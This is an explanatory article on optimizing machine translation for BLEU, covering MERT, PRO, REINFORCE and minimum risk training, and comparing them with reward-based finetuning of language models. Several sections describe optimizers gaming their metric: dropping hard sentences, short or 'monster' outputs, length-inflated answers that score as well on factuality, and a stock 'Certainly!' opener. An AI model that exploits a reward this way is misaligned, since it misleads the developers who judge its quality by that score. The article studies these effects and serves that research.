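# What machine translation's years of optimizing BLEU teach about finetuning language models with rewards

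## How machine translation is scored and trained

Machine translation is the automatic translation of text from one human language into another. Researchers compare systems mostly by automatic scores, the best known of which is BLEU (short for "bilingual evaluation understudy"). It measures how many word sequences a system's translation shares with a human one. From 2003 on, researchers also trained on BLEU, adjusting their systems to raise the score. Later they began to score and train systems with learned metrics, which are neural networks trained on human quality ratings. Developers of large language models now do much the same when they finetune with rewards. The model writes an answer, the answer is scored, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Translation researchers had been training on automatic scores for well over a decade before this, and they recorded in detail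 what went wrong.

### BLEU

Kishore Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU in 2002 because human evaluation was slow and expensive. BLEU compares a system's translations of a set of test sentences with human translations of the same sentences, called references. The comparison uses n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, a program computes a precision pₙ, the share of the n-grams in the system's output that also occur in the reference. A repeated n-gram counts only as many times as it appears in the reference. Without this rule, known as clipping, an output of "the" repeated ten times would have perfect one-word precision against almost any English reference.

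The score is the geometric mean of the four precisions, multiplied by a brevity penalty (BP):

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

If the output is at least as long as the reference, BP is 1. If it is shorter, BP is exp(1 − r/c), where r is the reference length and c is the output length. Neubig and Watanabe (2016), in *Optimization for Statistical Machine Translation*, explain that precision needs this correction because a system could otherwise score well by translating only the easy words. BLEU runs from 0 to 1, though most people multiply it by 100 and talk about "BLEU points".

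For example, a reference translation might be "the committee did not approve the new budget on Friday". Candidate A is "the committee did approve the new budget on Friday". Candidate B is "on Friday the panel rejected the new budget".

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| One-word precision | 9/9 | 6/8 |
| Two-word precision | 7/8 | 3/7 |
| Three-word precision | 5/7 | 1/6 |
| Four-word precision | 3/6 | 0/5 |
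| Brevity penalty | 0.895 | 0.779 |
| BLEU | 0.67 | 0 |

Candidate A omits the word "not", which reverses the meaning. BLEU lowers its score only because a few n-grams no longer match and the output is one word too short. Candidate B is a fair translation, but it shares no four-word sequence with the reference, so its four-gram precision is zero, which makes the whole product zero.

BLEU was designed to score a whole test set rather than a single sentence. The program adds up matches and totals over all sentences before dividing. If A and B were a two-sentence test set, each with the reference above, the four-word precision would be 3/11 and BLEU would be 0.44, whereas the average of the two separate scores is 0.33. Post (2018) notes in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* that zero counts are rare in a real test set. Pooling reduces the effect of candidate B's bad luck, but it doesn't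 fix the problem with candidate A, because BLEU gives "not" the same weight as any other word.

Most later training methods need a score for each individual output, so researchers modified the formula. The common modification, BLEU+1, adds one to the numerator and denominator of every precision above the one-word level. Under BLEU+1, candidate A scores 0.70 and candidate B 0.28, so A still ranks higher but B gets some credit. Neubig and Watanabe caution that the average of these sentence scores is not a very accurate stand-in for BLEU on the whole test set. A system trained on sentence scores is thus optimizing something slightly different from the number its developers will report. The practice continues in *TensorBLEU* (2025), which describes an implementation that computes BLEU for each sentence on graphics processors during training.

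Reported BLEU scores also depend on choices unrelated to the translation system. Post scored the same English–Finnish output at 22.04 with one reference and 25.25 with two. Changing how the reference was split into words moved scores by about 1 point on average and by as much as 1.8, more than the improvement many papers claimed. His standardized tool, SacreBLEU, has since fixed much of this, but comparisons of scores across older papers are somewhat suspect.

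### Likelihood training and search

A neural translation system assigns a probability to each possible translation of a source text. It produces a translation one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. If the vocabulary contains only the 30,000 most frequent English words, about one word in 35 falls outside it, according to Stahlberg's review *Neural Machine Translation* (2019). To reduce this problem, most systems now build their vocabulary from units smaller than words. They usually start with single characters and repeatedly merge the two units that most often occur together, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size.

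At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, given the source text x and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole translation y is the product of these step probabilities. Ordinary training, or likelihood training, raises that product for human translations. In practice it minimizes

loss = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

where y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the reference. Given the source sentence and the prefix "the committee did", training pushes up the probability of "not". Because the probabilities sum to one, everything else goes down. Stahlberg shows that this is the same as fitting the model to a target distribution that puts probability one on the reference and zero on every other sentence. By that target, candidate B is exactly as wrong as gibberish. What rescues likelihood training is the size of the data: across millions of sentence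 pairs, human translators have phrased similar things in many ways, and the model ends up spreading its probability over them.

A trained model still needs a procedure for picking one translation. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability. Greedy search takes the most probable token at every step, so it can commit to a first word that has no good continuation. Comparing every possible translation is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more translations of up to 20 tokens than there are atoms in the observable universe. Beam search is a compromise that keeps the k best partial translations, extends each with every possible next token, and keeps the k best results. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) reports that beam search typically added one or two BLEU points and took about k times as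 much computation.

A wider beam finds translations to which the model assigns higher probability, but this improves translation only up to a point. In an English–German test by Stahlberg, BLEU peaked at a beam of 10 and then fell steadily, because the wider search found translations that were too short. The most probable translation under the model is often not the best one, and likelihood training alone does not fix this.

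### Training on the score itself

Ranzato and colleagues gave two reasons to train directly on the score. First, during likelihood training the model only continues correct prefixes, while in use it has to continue prefixes it generated itself. They named this mismatch exposure bias, and researchers have argued about its importance ever since. Second, people judged systems by BLEU, but likelihood training doesn't use BLEU.

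The objective that replaces likelihood is the expected score of the model's own outputs:

J(θ) = Σ p(y | x; θ) × r(y), summed over all possible outputs y

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and r(y) is the reward, for instance the BLEU+1 score of y against the reference. Researchers call the model a policy in this setting. Suppose that for the committee sentence the policy gives probability 0.3 to the reference wording, 0.5 to candidate A and 0.2 to candidate B. The expected score is then 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.28, or about 0.71. Moving all the probability to the reference wording would raise this score. But moving all of B's probability to A would also raise it, to 0.79, even though this replaces a fair translation with a false one.

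BLEU gives no useful gradient because a small change in the parameters usually leaves the system's top translation the same. The score then stays the same too, and when the translation does change, the score jumps. The expectation J(θ) avoids this problem because its probabilities change smoothly with the parameters. The reward can be any number that a program, a model or a person can supply. Summing over all possible outputs is infeasible, so training samples outputs from the policy and estimates the update from their rewards.

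Samples only help if some of them are decent. Ranzato and colleagues could not get reward training to converge from a randomly initialized model, which effectively chooses among roughly 10,000 words at each step, compared with about 50 after likelihood training. So they started from a likelihood-trained model and gradually introduced reward training, working backwards from the end of the sentence. On German–English translation, this raised BLEU from 17.74 to 20.73. Their summarization experiments showed that the gains were partly specific to the score used in training. A model trained on ROUGE, a related overlap score for summaries, reached only 5.80 BLEU, below the 8.16 of plain likelihood training, while a model trained on BLEU reached 9.32.

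Language model developers use the same objective in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLHF, people compare pairs of outputs, developers fit a reward model to these preferences, and r(y) is the reward model's score. In RLVR, a program checks the output, for example by checking a final answer in mathematics or running code against its tests, and r(y) is the result. In both cases, x is the prompt, the policy is the language model, and training maximizes the expected reward of the model's own outputs, often minus a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model.

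The second label fits translation only loosely. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026), a paper on legal texts, uses "simple verifiable rewards" consisting of a format rule and ChrF, which scores overlap in characters instead of words. A program can verify the overlap, but that doesn't show that the translation is right.

The two research communities share an objective but have had little contact. In *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) counted citations among papers on reward models and evaluation metrics and found that fewer than 10% went from one field to the other. The paper on InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that made RLHF widely known, cites none of the earlier work on reinforcement learning for text generation.

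### From BLEU to language models

Researchers tuned statistical translation systems on BLEU before neural ones. A statistical system of the early 2000s built its output from a large table of phrase pairs and ranked candidate translations by a weighted sum of features, such as the phrase translation probabilities, a fluency score from a language model, and the number of words. A year after BLEU appeared, Och (2003), in *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation*, proposed setting the weights to minimize the error of the system's top translations, which in practice usually meant 1 − BLEU. The tuning data was only around a thousand sentences and a typical system had only a few weights to set, so researchers could optimize BLEU over the whole set directly instead of optimizing expected scores. More than ten years later, Neubig and Watanabe still described this error as perhaps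 the most common training loss in the field. Tuning with it also first showed researchers how a system can exploit BLEU.

Neural networks replaced these systems in the mid-2010s, and because they had millions of parameters to set, the expected score became a more useful training objective. In addition to the work of Ranzato and colleagues, Shiqi Shen and colleagues applied minimum risk training to neural translation in 2016. Enthusiasm had faded by 2019, when Stahlberg reported that reinforcement learning had produced some gains in isolated experiments but struggled to improve on stronger systems.

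The reward changed around 2020. BLEURT, a learned metric, appeared in 2020, went through the field's annual comparison of metrics, and had been used as a reward by 2021. Gehrmann presents this path as a model for how new metrics could become rewards. Some newer metrics don't need a reference translation. They score a translation using only the source text, an approach called quality estimation, so systems can be trained on text that nobody has translated.

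In 2025 and 2026, developers began to turn general language models into translators, with reward-based training as the last step. Most of them use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a method from language model training that samples several outputs for each prompt and compares their rewards. *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026) lists several projects from 2025, with rewards that include the learned metric COMET and a mix of BLEU and COMET's reference-free version. *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes a reward in which a language model grades each translation for accuracy, fluency, consistency and cultural fit.

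Google's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) combines five rewards: the learned metric MetricX in its reference-free form, a model that marks individual errors, ChrF, a judge of whether the text sounds native, and a general-purpose reward model. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a project covering 1,600 languages, still experimented with BLEU, averaged with a ChrF variant, before settling on an equal mix of that variant and MetricX, with a KL penalty to keep the model near its starting point. *Mending the Holes* (2026), which trains on source text only, supplements its quality-estimation reward with checks on the output's language and word alignment, because a model can raise its estimated quality without translating any better.

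## What systems tuned to BLEU learned to exploit

Tuning a statistical translation system in the 2000s set only the feature weights, typically fifteen or twenty of them, and did not change the phrase table or the language model. One of these weights, on the number of words, controlled how long the translations were. Many of the problems that appeared over the next ten years involved translation length.

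### Minimum error rate training

Och's minimum error rate training (MERT) starts from a rough guess at the weights. The system uses these weights to translate each sentence in the tuning set and keeps a list of its best candidates, for example the top 1,000. It chooses the candidate with the highest weighted sum of features as its translation. MERT then looks for weights that would lead the system to pick better translations from the lists.

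Minimum error rate training searches along one direction at a time, in the simplest case by varying one weight and holding the others fixed. *Lattice-based Minimum Error Rate Training for Statistical Machine Translation* (Macherey, Och and colleagues, 2008) describes the search geometrically. Each candidate's total score, plotted against the varying weight, is a straight line. The line's slope is the candidate's value for the feature that weight multiplies, and its height at zero is the other features' contribution.

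Suppose only w, the weight on word count, varies, and a sentence has three candidate translations. The first has 6 words and a total of −2 + 6w, the second has 9 words and a total of −5 + 9w, and the third has 13 words and a total of −13 + 13w. The system chooses the candidate with the highest total, which is the 6-word candidate when w is below 1, the 9-word candidate when w is between 1 and 2, and the 13-word candidate when w is above 2. The translation changes only at w = 1 and w = 2, so three intervals cover every possible value of w.

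The program finds these crossing points for every sentence and merges them into one list. It then computes the BLEU of the whole tuning set in each interval between them and moves w into the interval with the highest score. This search requires no gradient, so it works even though BLEU changes in sudden jumps. After adjusting the weights, the system translates the tuning set again, because the new weights may favor candidates that were not on the old candidate lists. The program adds these to the lists and repeats the search until no new candidates appear. Macherey and colleagues point out that a candidate list holds only a tiny fraction of the possible translations, so without this step the weights would overfit to the candidates on it.

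MERT optimizes BLEU over a whole set of sentences. The brevity penalty compares the total length of the output with the total length of the references, so extra words in one sentence make up for missing words in another. Suppose a set has 100 sentences with ten-word references, and a system's output is 1,050 words long. If the system instead returns nothing for its five worst sentences, each of which had ten words, the output shrinks to 1,000 words. That is exactly the reference length, so there is still no brevity penalty. Precision goes up because the deleted words matched the references less often than the rest, so BLEU improves even though five sentences now have no translation.

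Researchers ran into such problems when they compared versions of the same system. One remedy was a strict brevity penalty, which stops long sentences from compensating for short ones. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2009) report in *Introduction to China's CWMT2008 Machine Translation Evaluation* that China's 2008 evaluation adopted BLEU-SBP, a revised BLEU with this penalty.

### Pairwise ranking optimization

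MERT works only for a small number of feature weights. Hopkins and May tested this on artificial data in *Tuning as Ranking* (2011). They made up a hidden set of weights, used it to score 100 random candidates for each of 500 sentences, and checked whether MERT could recover the weights from the scores. MERT rapidly got worse at this as they raised the number of features from 10 to 1,000. When they used MERT to tune real systems with hundreds or thousands of features, the systems stayed near 0 BLEU in every round.

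Their alternative, pairwise ranking optimization (PRO), keeps MERT's candidate lists but replaces the line search with a classifier. For each sentence, PRO does the following:

1. It draws 5,000 random pairs of candidates.
2. It discards pairs whose BLEU+1 scores differ by less than 0.05.
3. It keeps the 50 pairs with the largest differences.
4. It trains a linear classifier on the pairs from all sentences to pick the better candidate in each.

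In one example, the French sentence is "il ne va pas". The candidate "he goes not" has feature values (2, 4) and a score of 0.28, and "she not go" has (6, 1) and a score of 0.12. Subtracting the second candidate's feature values from the first's gives (−4, 3), and the classifier is trained to find weights that make the weighted sum of such differences positive. The translation system then uses those weights directly. RLHF reward models learn from pairs in much the same way.

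Hopkins and May tuned systems to BLEU with up to 6,333 features. On Arabic–English, going from 15 features to 6,333 raised test BLEU from 41.1 to 41.9. On Urdu–English, going from 15 features to 2,250 raised BLEU on the tuning set from 20.4 to 21.6 but lowered it on the test set from 18.2 to 18.1. The extra weights in the Urdu–English system had mostly fitted the tuning sentences.

Two of PRO's design choices caused trouble later. It scores each sentence separately, because BLEU for a whole set is not a sum of sentence scores, and it favors the pairs of translations whose scores differ most. Hopkins and May wanted the system to prefer good translations to bad ones and cared little about small differences. They chose the settings by trial and error with a single Urdu–English system.

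### Short translations

Systems tuned with PRO produced translations that were too short. Moses, a widely used open-source translation toolkit, had an option to run a few rounds of MERT after PRO to correct the length. Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel (2012) looked for the cause in *Optimizing for Sentence-Level BLEU+1 Yields Short Translations*. They tuned Arabic–English systems on an evaluation set with four references per sentence and on a set of TED talks with one. With PRO, the output was 98.1% as long as the references on the first set and 95.8% on the second. With MERT, it was within 1% of the reference length on both.

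Part of the problem was the smoothing in BLEU+1. It adds one match to each precision, as if the reference contained an extra n-gram, but the brevity penalty still uses the original reference length. According to Nakov and colleagues, this inflates precision relative to the brevity penalty, so leaving out doubtful words lowers the score less than it would under BLEU. Their simplest fix was to add one word to the reference length too. With the TED tuning and test sets swapped, this raised translation length from 95.2% to 99.1% of the reference length and improved test BLEU by 0.65. In the other two setups, the gains were only 0.20 and 0.04.

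The rest of the bias came mainly from scoring sentences in isolation. A sentence that runs longer than its reference loses precision and gains nothing from the extra length, so each sentence tends to be slightly short, and the shortfalls add up. When BLEU is computed over the whole set, a long sentence can offset a short one, so the same pooling that lets a system skip hard sentences also helps keep the overall length right. When the researchers had PRO score each sentence together with running counts from other sentences, the length ratio on the tuning sets became exactly 1.

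They also tried the reverse with MIRA (the margin infused relaxed algorithm), another tuning method for large feature sets. MIRA normally uses running counts and has no length problem, but with sentence-level BLEU+1 it produced short translations too. The optimizers were raising the score they were given. On the TED tuning set, ordinary PRO had a higher average sentence score than PRO with running counts (32.03 against 31.50), though its BLEU for the whole set was slightly lower.

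The fixes could also overcorrect. One removed the cap on the brevity penalty, so that outputs longer than the reference received a bonus. This added 0.36 BLEU on the set with four references, but on the TED talks it made the translations too long and lowered BLEU by 0.71. The researchers suggested trying several fixes and keeping the one that brought the length closest to the references on the tuning set.

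### Monsters

Smoothing matters less in long sentences, where the counts are larger, so the same team tried tuning on only the longer half of the tuning set, expecting this to reduce the length problem. Instead, *A Tale about PRO and Monsters* (Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel, 2013) reports that test BLEU fell by three points. This drop did not occur with MERT or MIRA.

The lists had filled with "monsters", candidates that were far too long and almost worthless. In the first round, the better candidate in each pair was on average slightly longer than the worse one (45.2 words against 44.6), so PRO learned to favor length too strongly. The worse candidates averaged 70 words in the second round and 261 in the third, about five times as long as the references. One monster consisted largely of "the", "of", "our" and commas.

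PRO did not recover from this, even though it learns from comparisons and BLEU+1 gave the monsters very low scores. It keeps the 50 pairs with the largest score differences, which are those between a monster and a decent translation. It also keeps candidates from all earlier rounds. Once monsters appeared, they dominated the training pairs, and PRO rarely compared two plausible translations. The weights then fluctuated from round to round without improving.

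To see whether the score was the cause, Nakov and colleagues again swapped the objectives of PRO and MIRA. The table combines the results of both papers. The length ratios come from ordinary tuning on the set with four references, and the BLEU scores come from tuning on its longer half.

| Method | Objective | Length ratio | Test BLEU after tuning on long sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRO | Sentence-level BLEU+1 | 0.981 | 44.57 |
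| PRO | BLEU with running counts | 1.000 | 21.35 |
| MIRA | Sentence-level BLEU+1 | 0.986 | 47.59 |
| MIRA | BLEU with running counts | 1.006 | 47.80 |

The short translations come from the objective, whichever method optimizes it, but the monsters come from PRO, and the objective that fixed the lengths makes them worse. The monsters don't exploit any part of BLEU's formula, so changing the formula could not get rid of them. Changing which pairs PRO learned from worked. Rejecting pairs that differed in length by more than five words raised test BLEU from 44.70 to 48.09, and accepting pairs at random raised it to 47.87. Random acceptance did slightly worse on the full tuning set, where there were no monsters and the clearer contrasts were useful.

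### Results that changed from run to run

Two tuning runs on the same data could end with different weights. *Tuning as Ranking* describes the standard MERT procedure, which searches from 20 random starting points and keeps the best result. BLEU has many local peaks, so the search can miss the highest one. *Optimal Search for Minimum Error Rate Training* presents an algorithm that always finds the best weights for a given set of candidate translation lists, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of sentences.

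In the monster experiments, PRO's test BLEU had a standard deviation over three runs of only 0.05 when tuned on the full set and 0.27 when tuned on the long sentences. With a partial remedy that discarded candidates of unusual length, it was 2.0. Presumably the monsters affected some of those runs and not others. Even much smaller variation was a problem, because a lucky run could be mistaken for a better system. In 2011, Jonathan Clark and colleagues proposed repeating the tuning several times to control for this. In *APRO*, Dreyer and Dong (2015) still listed the need for multiple runs as a drawback of MERT, MIRA and PRO. Their method ranks all pairs of candidates instead of a random sample, so it gives the same result every time from the same starting weights.

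### Was BLEU the wrong target?

All these fixes aimed to raise BLEU scores, but some researchers doubted that higher scores were worth having. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of Bleu in Machine Translation Research*, complained that papers routinely cited BLEU as evidence of better translation without showing a single example. They also questioned whether optimizing BLEU guarantees better translations.

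The formula gives some grounds for doubt, because BLEU ignores where in the sentence the matching word sequences occur. The earlier candidate "the committee did approve the new budget on Friday" scored 0.67. Swapping its two halves gives "approve the new budget on Friday the committee did", which has the same number of matches at every length and so also scores 0.67. Statistical systems probably produced few sentences this scrambled because, unlike neural networks, they had a fixed language model that favored fluent text, and tuning could only change how much weight it had.

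BLEU's designers also assumed several references for each text, but evaluation campaigns often supplied only one, as Song, Cohn and Specia (2013) note. NIST (2008), the US standards institute that ran regular translation evaluations, observed that systems optimized on metrics "fail in the same respects that the metrics fail."

Researchers also tried tuning to several other metrics that might improve on BLEU. METEOR gives more weight to recall, the share of the reference that appears in the output. Nakov and colleagues mention that tuning to it could make translations extremely wordy, as a recall-heavy formula would encourage. BLEU+1 has the opposite bias. TER counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference. It agreed well with human judgments of finished translations, yet people tended to prefer systems tuned to BLEU over systems tuned to TER. Whether they preferred systems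 tuned to BLEU or to METEOR depended on the source language. A metric's agreement with human ratings of existing translations was therefore a poor guide to how well it would work as a tuning target, and in 2010 BLEU was still a reasonable choice.

### Length in RLHF

With language models, the usual worry is that outputs get too long. An RLHF reward model has no reference answer to compare lengths with, and it learns from human choices, which often favor longer answers. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured this in *BLEUBERI* on about 900 conversations from Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two models. A rule that always picks the longer answer agreed with the users 65.1% of the time, while a strong reward model with 8 billion parameters agreed 76.7% of the time. The length rule thus achieves more than half of the reward model's improvement over random guessing. Some of the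 users' preference for length is legitimate, since a longer answer may contain more of what they wanted.

It is less clear whether training on such a reward makes answers longer. Chang and colleagues trained three small open models with a reward model and compared them with versions finetuned by likelihood training. Llama-3.1-8B's answers averaged 764 tokens with the reward model and 675 with likelihood training. Qwen2.5-7B's answers were much shorter with the reward model, averaging 554 tokens against 947, partly because the likelihood-trained version was more repetitive. The researchers cut off answers at 512 tokens during reward training, which limited how far length could grow.

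On short factual questions, the pattern looked more like length exploitation. Qwen2.5-7B wrote 234 tokens per answer when trained with a reward model and 125 when trained with BLEU as the reward. Evidence from web searches supported 56% of the first version's claims and 64% of the second's. Their overall factuality scores were still nearly the same (60.7 and 60.5), because the score also rises with the number of supported claims, so a longer, less accurate answer can score just as well.

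### BLEU as a reward for language models

*BLEUBERI* mainly studies that second kind of training, with BLEU as the reward for following general instructions. The results are surprisingly good after twenty years of complaints about BLEU. On the Chatbot Arena conversations, BLEU with five references written by language models scored the users' preferred answer higher 74.2% of the time, only a few points below the reward models.

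Chang and colleagues started with 50,000 prompts that already had reference answers, 45% written by people and the rest by language models. They kept the 5,000 prompts on which the starting model's answers had the lowest BLEU, then trained the model on them using GRPO, with eight answers per prompt and BLEU as the reward. The table gives average scores on four instruction-following benchmarks, with a language model as the judge.

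| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random rewards | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Likelihood, one pass over the data | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Likelihood, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

Training with BLEU as the reward did nearly as well as training with the reward model on the larger Qwen model, somewhat worse on the smaller one, and slightly better on Llama. But likelihood training on the same reference answers for the same number of steps (last row) did about as well as the BLEU reward on Llama and better on both Qwen models. Most of the benefit may therefore come from the references, with BLEU as one of several ways to imitate them.

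In a small human evaluation, two of the paper's co-authors, who had not seen any outputs before, compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote which. One rated the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of cases and the other in 52.5%. Since these figures include ties, the second annotator preferred the reward-model version outright in 47.5% of cases. "On a par" therefore slightly overstates the second annotator's result, though it fairly describes the first's.

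One reason such a crude score could work here is that a good reference contains specific things that a good answer needs. When a user asked for the world's population in 2000, in both Ukrainian and English, BLEU ranked an answer with the correct figure of 6.1 billion above one that gave 6.955 billion, because the correct answer shared more text with the reference. How well BLEU works depends on where the reference comes from. With single references from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, BLEU's rankings matched users' over 72% of the time. With references from a Qwen model of half a billion parameters, they matched only 60.9% of the time, less often than the rule that picks the longer answer. In mathematics BLEU did poorly even with references from Claude, probably because equivalent answers can look quite different.

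Strong references can be a bad match for the training setup. Of the models that wrote references, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked highest on Chatbot Arena, but training Qwen2.5-7B on its answers gave an average score of only 34.6, barely above the starting model's. Gemini's answers averaged 670 tokens, while training cut off Qwen's at 512. Qwen often could not reach the reference length, so the brevity penalty probably outweighed the rest of the score.

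The choice of prompts also made a large difference. In a smaller run with 1,000 prompts, Qwen2.5-7B scored 45.3 when trained on the hardest prompts and 33.4 when trained on the easiest, which is worse than with no training. On hard prompts, the starting model often gave irrelevant answers. Asked for headlines about bio-energy, it wrote a Python exercise about baskets of fruit, with some Korean text in the middle. Word overlap easily separates an answer like that from a relevant one. On easy prompts, the sampled answers probably differ mostly in wording, so a higher BLEU score means little. Results with the reward model depended much less on the choice of prompts.

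Training on BLEU also requires a starting model that sometimes produces a good answer, as Ranzato and colleagues had found with their translation models. The Qwen models could already do this. Llama-3.1-8B was weaker at following instructions, so Chang and colleagues first trained it with likelihood on all 50,000 examples. Reward training made only one pass over 5,000 prompts, which may have been too short for the models to find BLEU's loopholes. However, after BLEU training, the smaller Qwen model began 51.6% of its answers with "Certainly!", even though the word occurs in fewer than 1% of the references and so added almost nothing to its BLEU score. With the reward model, 70.6% of answers began with "Sure!" instead. Chang and colleagues suspect that GRPO amplified a slight tendency left over from pretraining.

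## How a sentence-level score becomes a training update

BLEU gives a single number for a finished translation, but training has to change the probability of every token in it. To turn the score into these changes, researchers training neural translation systems mostly used REINFORCE or minimum risk training. PPO and GRPO, which developers now use to train language models, are closely related to both.

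### REINFORCE

The goal is to raise the expected reward J(θ) = Σ p(y | x; θ) × r(y). The reward of a given translation doesn't depend on the model's parameters, so only the probabilities have a gradient:

∇J = Σ r(y) × ∇p(y)

This sum runs over every possible translation, which makes it useless as it stands. But the derivative of log p(y) is ∇p(y) / p(y), so ∇p(y) equals p(y) × ∇log p(y). Substituting this gives

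∇J = Σ p(y) × r(y) × ∇log p(y)

Every term now contains the factor p(y), so the sum is an average over translations drawn from the policy, and a few samples are enough to estimate it. Each training step draws a translation, scores it, and moves the parameters slightly in the direction r(y) × ∇log p(y). Ronald Williams published this rule as REINFORCE in 1992.

When y is the reference, ∇log p(y) is the gradient of likelihood training. REINFORCE is therefore likelihood training on the model's own output, weighted by the reward. Because log p(y) is a sum over tokens, every token in the translation gets the same weight, whether or not it contributed to the score.

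### Baselines

BLEU is never negative, so plain REINFORCE with BLEU as the reward never directly lowers the probability of a translation it samples. Bad translations lose probability only because good ones gain more when they are sampled. Subtracting a baseline b from the reward r(y) lets the update directly lower the probability of sampled translations that score below b. As long as b doesn't depend on the sampled translation, the average update stays the same, because the extra term is b × Σ p(y) × ∇log p(y) = b × ∇Σ p(y), which is zero since the probabilities always sum to one.

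The earlier committee example had an expected score of 0.706. With that as the baseline, the weights become:

| Sampled output | Probability | Weight without baseline | Weight with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference wording | 0.3 | +1.00 | +0.294 |
| Candidate A (omits "not") | 0.5 | +0.70 | −0.006 |
| Candidate B (fair paraphrase) | 0.2 | +0.28 | −0.426 |

The baseline also reduces noise. Suppose the model has one adjustable number for each of these outputs and converts the three numbers into probabilities with a softmax. The average update to the reference wording's number is +0.088 with or without the baseline, but the standard deviation of a one-sample update is 0.40 without it and 0.09 with it. Estimating the average update equally precisely without the baseline would therefore take about twenty times as many samples.

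In practice nobody knows the expected reward, so researchers estimate it. Ranzato and colleagues trained a small linear model to predict the reward at each word from the network's internal state. In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) used a running average of past rewards as the baseline, subtracting it from each new reward. They adapted a German–English system to TED talks using one sample per sentence, and BLEU rose from 20.35 to 22.62 without the baseline and to 24.53 with it. When the system had already trained on TED talks, the baseline added only 0.16 BLEU.

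Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, found no benefit from a learned baseline, which changed BLEU by at most 0.04 on three translation tasks. They suggest that a well-trained translation model concentrates its probability so heavily that a single sample represents the average output fairly well. This would also fit the results on TED talks, because a model's probability is less concentrated on unfamiliar text and it has more bad outputs to unlearn.

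### Why training cannot start from random

One reward per sentence carries little information, as a randomly initialized model shows. Suppose the model picks ten words at random from a vocabulary of 30,000. The committee reference contains nine different words, so the chance that any of them appears in the output is about 1 in 330. If none appears, BLEU+1 is zero and REINFORCE doesn't change the model. If one appears, the score is about 0.11, and the update makes all ten words more probable, including the nine wrong ones.

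Ranzato and colleagues failed to train a model with rewards from a random start. Six years later, Kiegeland and Kreutzer still expected every method they tested to fail from scratch, because it would lack samples with any reward. Likelihood training doesn't have this problem because the reference translation gives the right word at every position.

### MIXER

Ranzato and colleagues called their solution MIXER (mixed incremental cross-entropy REINFORCE). It starts with the usual likelihood training, then switches to REINFORCE a few words at a time, working backward from the end of the sentence. In the first stage of the switch, likelihood training still covers all but the last two or three words. The model samples those words itself, and REINFORCE adjusts their probabilities according to the reward. Each later stage adds another two or three words, until REINFORCE covers the whole sentence.

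For the committee sentence with a step of three, the model would first receive "the committee did not approve the new" and have to finish it. It has a good chance of writing "budget on Friday" or something close, and if the score is low, only a few words can have caused it. In the next stage, the model would receive "the committee did not" and write the remaining six words.

Mixing the two losses without the gradual handover was not enough to get training working. The table compares MIXER with likelihood training and with data as demonstrator (DAD), which is likelihood training that sometimes feeds the model its own previous word instead of the reference's. All systems used greedy search.

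| Task and score | Likelihood | DAD | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization (ROUGE-2) | 13.01 | 12.18 | 16.22 |
| German–English translation (BLEU) | 17.74 | 20.12 | 20.73 |
| Image captioning (BLEU) | 27.8 | 28.16 | 29.16 |

In translation, DAD achieved about 80% of MIXER's gain without a reward, so most of the gain may have come from training on the model's own words, which was one of the two reasons for MIXER. Summarization provides better evidence that the reward helped, since DAD lowered the score there and MIXER raised it by more than three points.

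DAD always trains the model to write the reference's next word, whatever the model has written so far, and this flaw may explain its uneven results. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", DAD trains it to write "walk" again. MIXER scores the finished sentence, so it doesn't force a particular word.

MIXER with greedy search also beat the other methods with beam search on two of the three tasks, and ran much faster. But it learned from only one sample per sentence, and Ranzato and colleagues wanted to know what a broader search during training would add.

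### Minimum risk training

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, drew up to 100 samples per sentence. They removed duplicates, added the reference, and treated this set S as if it contained every possible translation. Within the set, each candidate gets the probability

Q(y) = p(y)^α / Σ p(y′)^α, summed over all y′ in S

Training then raises the expected reward under Q, which is Σ Q(y) × r(y). ("Risk" is the expected loss, and the loss here is minus the sentence's BLEU.)

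The exponent α controls how strongly Q depends on the model's own probabilities. Whole-sentence probabilities can differ enormously. If one candidate is ten billion times as probable as another, then with α = 1 it gets practically all of the probability in Q. With α = 0.005, the value Shen and colleagues chose, it gets only 1.12 times as much as the other. They found the choice of α critical. BLEU was dramatically lower at 0.1, and 0.0001 was also worse than 0.005.

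The gradient for one set of candidates works out to

α × Σ Q(y) × (r(y) − r̄) × ∇log p(y)

where r̄ is the average reward under Q. This looks like REINFORCE with a built-in baseline. Candidates above the set's average become more probable and those below it less probable, and no separate model has to predict the reward.

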